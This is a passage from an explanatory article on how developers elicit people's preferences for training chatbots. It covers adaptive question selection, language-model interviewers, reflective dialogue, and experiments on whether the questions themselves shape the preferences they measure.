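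The distinction between partial return and regret matters little for most chatbot labels, which concern a single response, but it would matter more for whole conversations. Suppose a user mentions being tired, and one chatbot immediately lists possible causes while another first asks about sleep and medication. After two messages, labellers asked about immediate outcomes would favour the first chatbot, while those asked about decision-making might favour the second. A developer who chooses the wording of the question therefore partly decides how the chatbot should behave, and should be as open about that choice as about any other guideline.

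An independent check could help separate measuring preferences from changing them. In the delivery game, the researchers could see how many points the resulting vehicle earned. A chatbot has no such score, but a developer could train one version on answers from annotators who had learned the new way of judging and another on answers from annotators who hadn't. People without this training could then use both versions and say later which had helped them more. If they preferred the first version, the training probably helped annotators express something users care about. If only the trained annotators preferred it, the training may have changed their preferences.

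## Can questions from a machine help people state what they want?

An ordinary form gives every annotator the same task, but a program can choose each question based on the person's earlier answers. It can pick the next comparison to show, or ask people in conversation what they care about. A conversation can bring up things that no comparison would reveal, but the program's questions can also suggest answers to people.

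### Choosing the next comparison

Suppose a program is trying to find out whether someone likes short or long answers, and considers both equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, apply a rule from information theory to robots that learn from people's choices:

information from a question = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew the person's preferences

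If the two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.29 bits for a 95% to 5% split. The amount subtracted reflects how unreliably people answer. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Choice | Picks the first option if they like short answers | Picks the first option if they like long answers | Information |
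|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer or a wrong one of equal length | 95% | 95% | 0.29 − 0.29 = 0 bits |
| 50 words or 350 words | 95% | 5% | 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits |
| 190 words or 210 words | 55% | 45% | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 bits |

The program can predict that people will pick the correct answer, so it learns nothing about length from their choice. It can't predict the answer to either question about length, but the question with the larger difference in length is far more useful. Picking 50 words over 350 raises the chance that the person likes short answers from 50% to 95%, while picking 190 words over 210 raises it only to 55%.

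A program that ignores human error would rate the two questions about length equally, because a perfect answer to either would resolve the uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that doesn't know how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would rule out half the possible speeds if the owner could tell the two apart, but nobody can. The researchers proved that a popular older method gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options.

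They then tested the two methods on people, 15 using simulations and 12 using a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. People found the questions chosen by the information rule easier. In the two simulations where the researchers checked, people also preferred the behaviour the program learned from those answers.

Hard questions become difficult to avoid as the program learns more. Once it has narrowed someone's ideal answer to between 180 and 220 words, only questions about differences the person barely notices can narrow the range further. Bıyık and colleagues therefore give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes, and stop when no remaining question is informative enough to justify its penalty.

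Careful selection has helped chatbots less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of their own responses. Choosing pairs based on the model's uncertainty was not consistently better than choosing them at random, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did sometimes protect one small model's general abilities, which random selection could badly damage.

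The method selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses that the model scored far apart. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also proposes favouring pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. But AI judges supplied the labels in Oh and colleagues' experiment, so it couldn't show whether people would have answered some questions more reliably than others. The choice of questions may also matter more when a program has to learn one person's wishes from a few answers.

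### A language model as interviewer

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people and then predict their decisions. The 388 participants each said which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

GPT-4 asked each person only one type of question. Some people got open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoyed and why. Others got yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked articles about health and wellness. A third group judged edge cases that GPT-4 had made up, such as an unusual email address. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph of instructions or, in the article task only, labelled existing articles.

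After up to five minutes of this, each person judged a new set of 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read what the person had said earlier and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each item. If it estimated 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was how far and how quickly this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person.

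In the version Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, open questions significantly outperformed written instructions for articles and email addresses, and roughly matched them for bread. They also outperformed labelled examples for articles. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less.

The advantage of GPT-4's questions was partly speed. The final predictions after five minutes were still generally better with GPT-4's questions than with the other methods, but the improvement was not always statistically significant. Written instructions were also a weak baseline in the email task, where predictions were slightly worse with them than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the same records,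 open questions still did best for articles but not for email addresses.

People also overestimated how well they had described their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had written instructions about articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 on average. After they saw the test articles, the average fell to 3.9. For the bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

An interviewer can waste this opportunity by staying on one subject too long. When Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, one person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and was still getting questions about it more than ten turns later. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on running as preparation for emergencies.

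Developers can train a model to ask better questions. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) did this with 25,500 combinations of a task and an invented person, played by another model. After two rounds of training, the model's final responses beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. However, the invented people had their preferences from the start, so this training couldn't show whether a question changes what a real person wants.

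### From a vague idea to a rule

One participant in the email task had a general sense of what an address should look like. GPT-4 asked whether to limit the length of the parts before and after the @ sign. The participant replied, "we need a 128 characters limit for username", and wanted the same limit for the part after the @ sign. A program can check this rule by counting characters.

| Part of the rule | Who supplied it |
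|---|---|
| Length might matter | Machine |
| Each part of the address could have its own limit | Machine |
| There should be a limit | Person, choosing between two options from the machine |
| The limit is 128 characters | Person |
| Both parts have the same limit | Person |

The number came from the participant, since nothing in the question hinted at it. The idea of a limit may not have, because the participant might never have thought about length without the question. GPT-4 did at least offer the alternative of allowing any length. A question such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" offers only one side, and some people tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer asks, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence.

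A developer can test whether people tend to say yes regardless of the question by asking one random group whether there should be a length limit and another whether any length should be allowed. If 70% say yes to the limit and 50% say yes to any length, the total is 120%, so at least 20% of people would have said yes to both contradictory questions if asked.

### Dialogue that asks people to reflect

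In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) went further and had a language model suggest considerations to people. In their first study, 21 participants judged whether a computer character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples and garbage in orchards with different owners. In the second, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

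The program first showed each person a few varied cases and asked for a judgement and an explanation. GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others. The person said whether these mattered and could revise their view. Next, the program showed the case it was least sure about, using this measure:

uncertainty = 1 − |probability of "respectful" − probability of "disrespectful"|

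Probabilities of 55% and 45% give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 90% and 10% give 0.2. Unlike Bıyık and colleagues' rule, this measure doesn't account for whether the person would also find the case hard. Finally, a language model read the whole conversation and used it to judge new cases, acting as a reward model for that person.

| Method | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on car accidents |
|---|---|---|
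| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explained examples without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Reflection improved the predictions in both studies, though the second had only nine people and its result was barely significant. Plain labels did much better for car accidents, perhaps because the network received each case as a ready-made list of 26 relevant numbers.

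The dialogue needed only four to six examples from each person, which Blair and colleagues count as an advantage, but it took an average of 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants labelled 50 cases in about 14 and 12 minutes respectively, so 30 labels would have taken roughly eight and seven minutes. Labelling was quicker and more accurate for car accidents, while the dialogue was more accurate for respect but took about twice as long.

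### Talking about decisions or making them

A longer interview doesn't necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each. A model given the interviews predicted people's decisions on questions of value no better than a model that knew nothing about them, and no better than always predicting the majority's answer. The study concludes that such interviews reveal people's traits, but not how they make decisions.

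Li and colleagues got useful answers in five minutes, but they asked about the same decisions they later tested. Someone who describes themselves as cautious in an interview may still want a chatbot to list every possible cause of tiredness. An interviewer could find this out by asking about tiredness, or by showing the person two responses and asking them to choose.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as accurately as instructions they had written for an AI. People often misjudged which method worked better and picked the less accurate one, so a developer who lets users pick the method may get worse information.

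Interviewers can also ask about the wrong qualities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with their ratings of 29,347 responses. The survey asked about seven general qualities. Features it left out, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text-based measures of those seven. An interviewer who asks only about general qualities would miss these features, but one who also collects choices could notice a pattern and ask about it.

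### Do the questions create the preference?

The accuracy figures for reflective dialogue have two possible explanations. The dialogue may have helped people express what they already valued, or given them new criteria that they then applied to the test cases. Blair and colleagues collected the test labels after the dialogue, so either effect would make the predictions more accurate. Several participants did revise their idea of respect after the machine suggested other features. If people had also labelled some cases before the dialogue, the researchers could have checked whether the model predicted those earlier judgements too.

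Li and colleagues looked for such an influence and found none. People who had answered GPT-4's questions said yes to each test item about as often as people who had written instructions. This is evidence against large shifts in one direction, but the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, such as one person becoming stricter and another more lenient. Writing instructions may also have changed people's views, and the comparison had no group that judged the items without doing either task first.

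Wording alone can sway a decision. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of the equivalent 10% mortality rate. A longer exchange can also shift more general views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with a chatbot or to read a fixed AI-written response to it, and reports that conversation temporarily shifted the values people prioritised towards a more personal focus. These chatbots were helping people decide what advice to give, so the result may not apply to an interviewer that only asks questions.

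Being asked questions can also make people less critical of the responses that follow. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one response met a person's wish to install the lock themselves but gave a two-week delivery time when the deadline was one week.

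| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because responses that followed questions also fitted the person's answers. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty responses when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it did not. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with the topics it had asked about. So if an interviewer ends by summarising someone's preferences and asking whether the summary is right, their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

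Defenders of reflective dialogue can reply that a preference isn't false just because a question prompted it. Blair and colleagues draw on the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's argument that people facing an unfamiliar case have to work out what their values imply. Someone who had judged respect only by whether the character stayed in its own orchard might be glad to be reminded that clearing up garbage also counts. A friend's question can also prompt someone to reconsider, and we don't usually say the friend invented the resulting view.

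This reply is convincing only if people still hold the view later. In the poster study, people who had given reasons were less satisfied with their choice weeks later, though not on the day. Asking people to approve their new criteria at the end of a dialogue would miss a later change like this. Hiding where a description came from at least removes one source of bias. *AI and My Values* (2026) had people compare two unlabelled charts of their values, one from a standard survey and one inferred by a language model from their chats. 75% of them judged the survey chart more accurate, and 25% chose the model's chart.

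A stronger test would use interviewers that make opposite suggestions. In the case of the chatbot user who has been tired for weeks, one interviewer could ask one group whether listing illnesses might frighten the user, and another could ask a second group whether leaving them out might delay treatment. A third group would have no interview. A month later, everyone would choose between new pairs of medical responses, with no reminder of the interview.

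If about 60% of each interviewed group choose the more cautious responses, the suggestions had no lasting effect. The developer can then check whether those two groups choose more consistently than the third, which would suggest that the questions helped them work out what they wanted. If the figures are 75% and 45%, the interviewer has partly determined the preference. The developer should then ask each group the other group's question and have everyone choose again. If the gap closes, each group had been missing a consideration it cares about, and a fair interviewer would raise both. If the gap remains, people's preferences depend on which question they heard first, and the developer can't find out which group to follow by asking for more reflection of the same kind.
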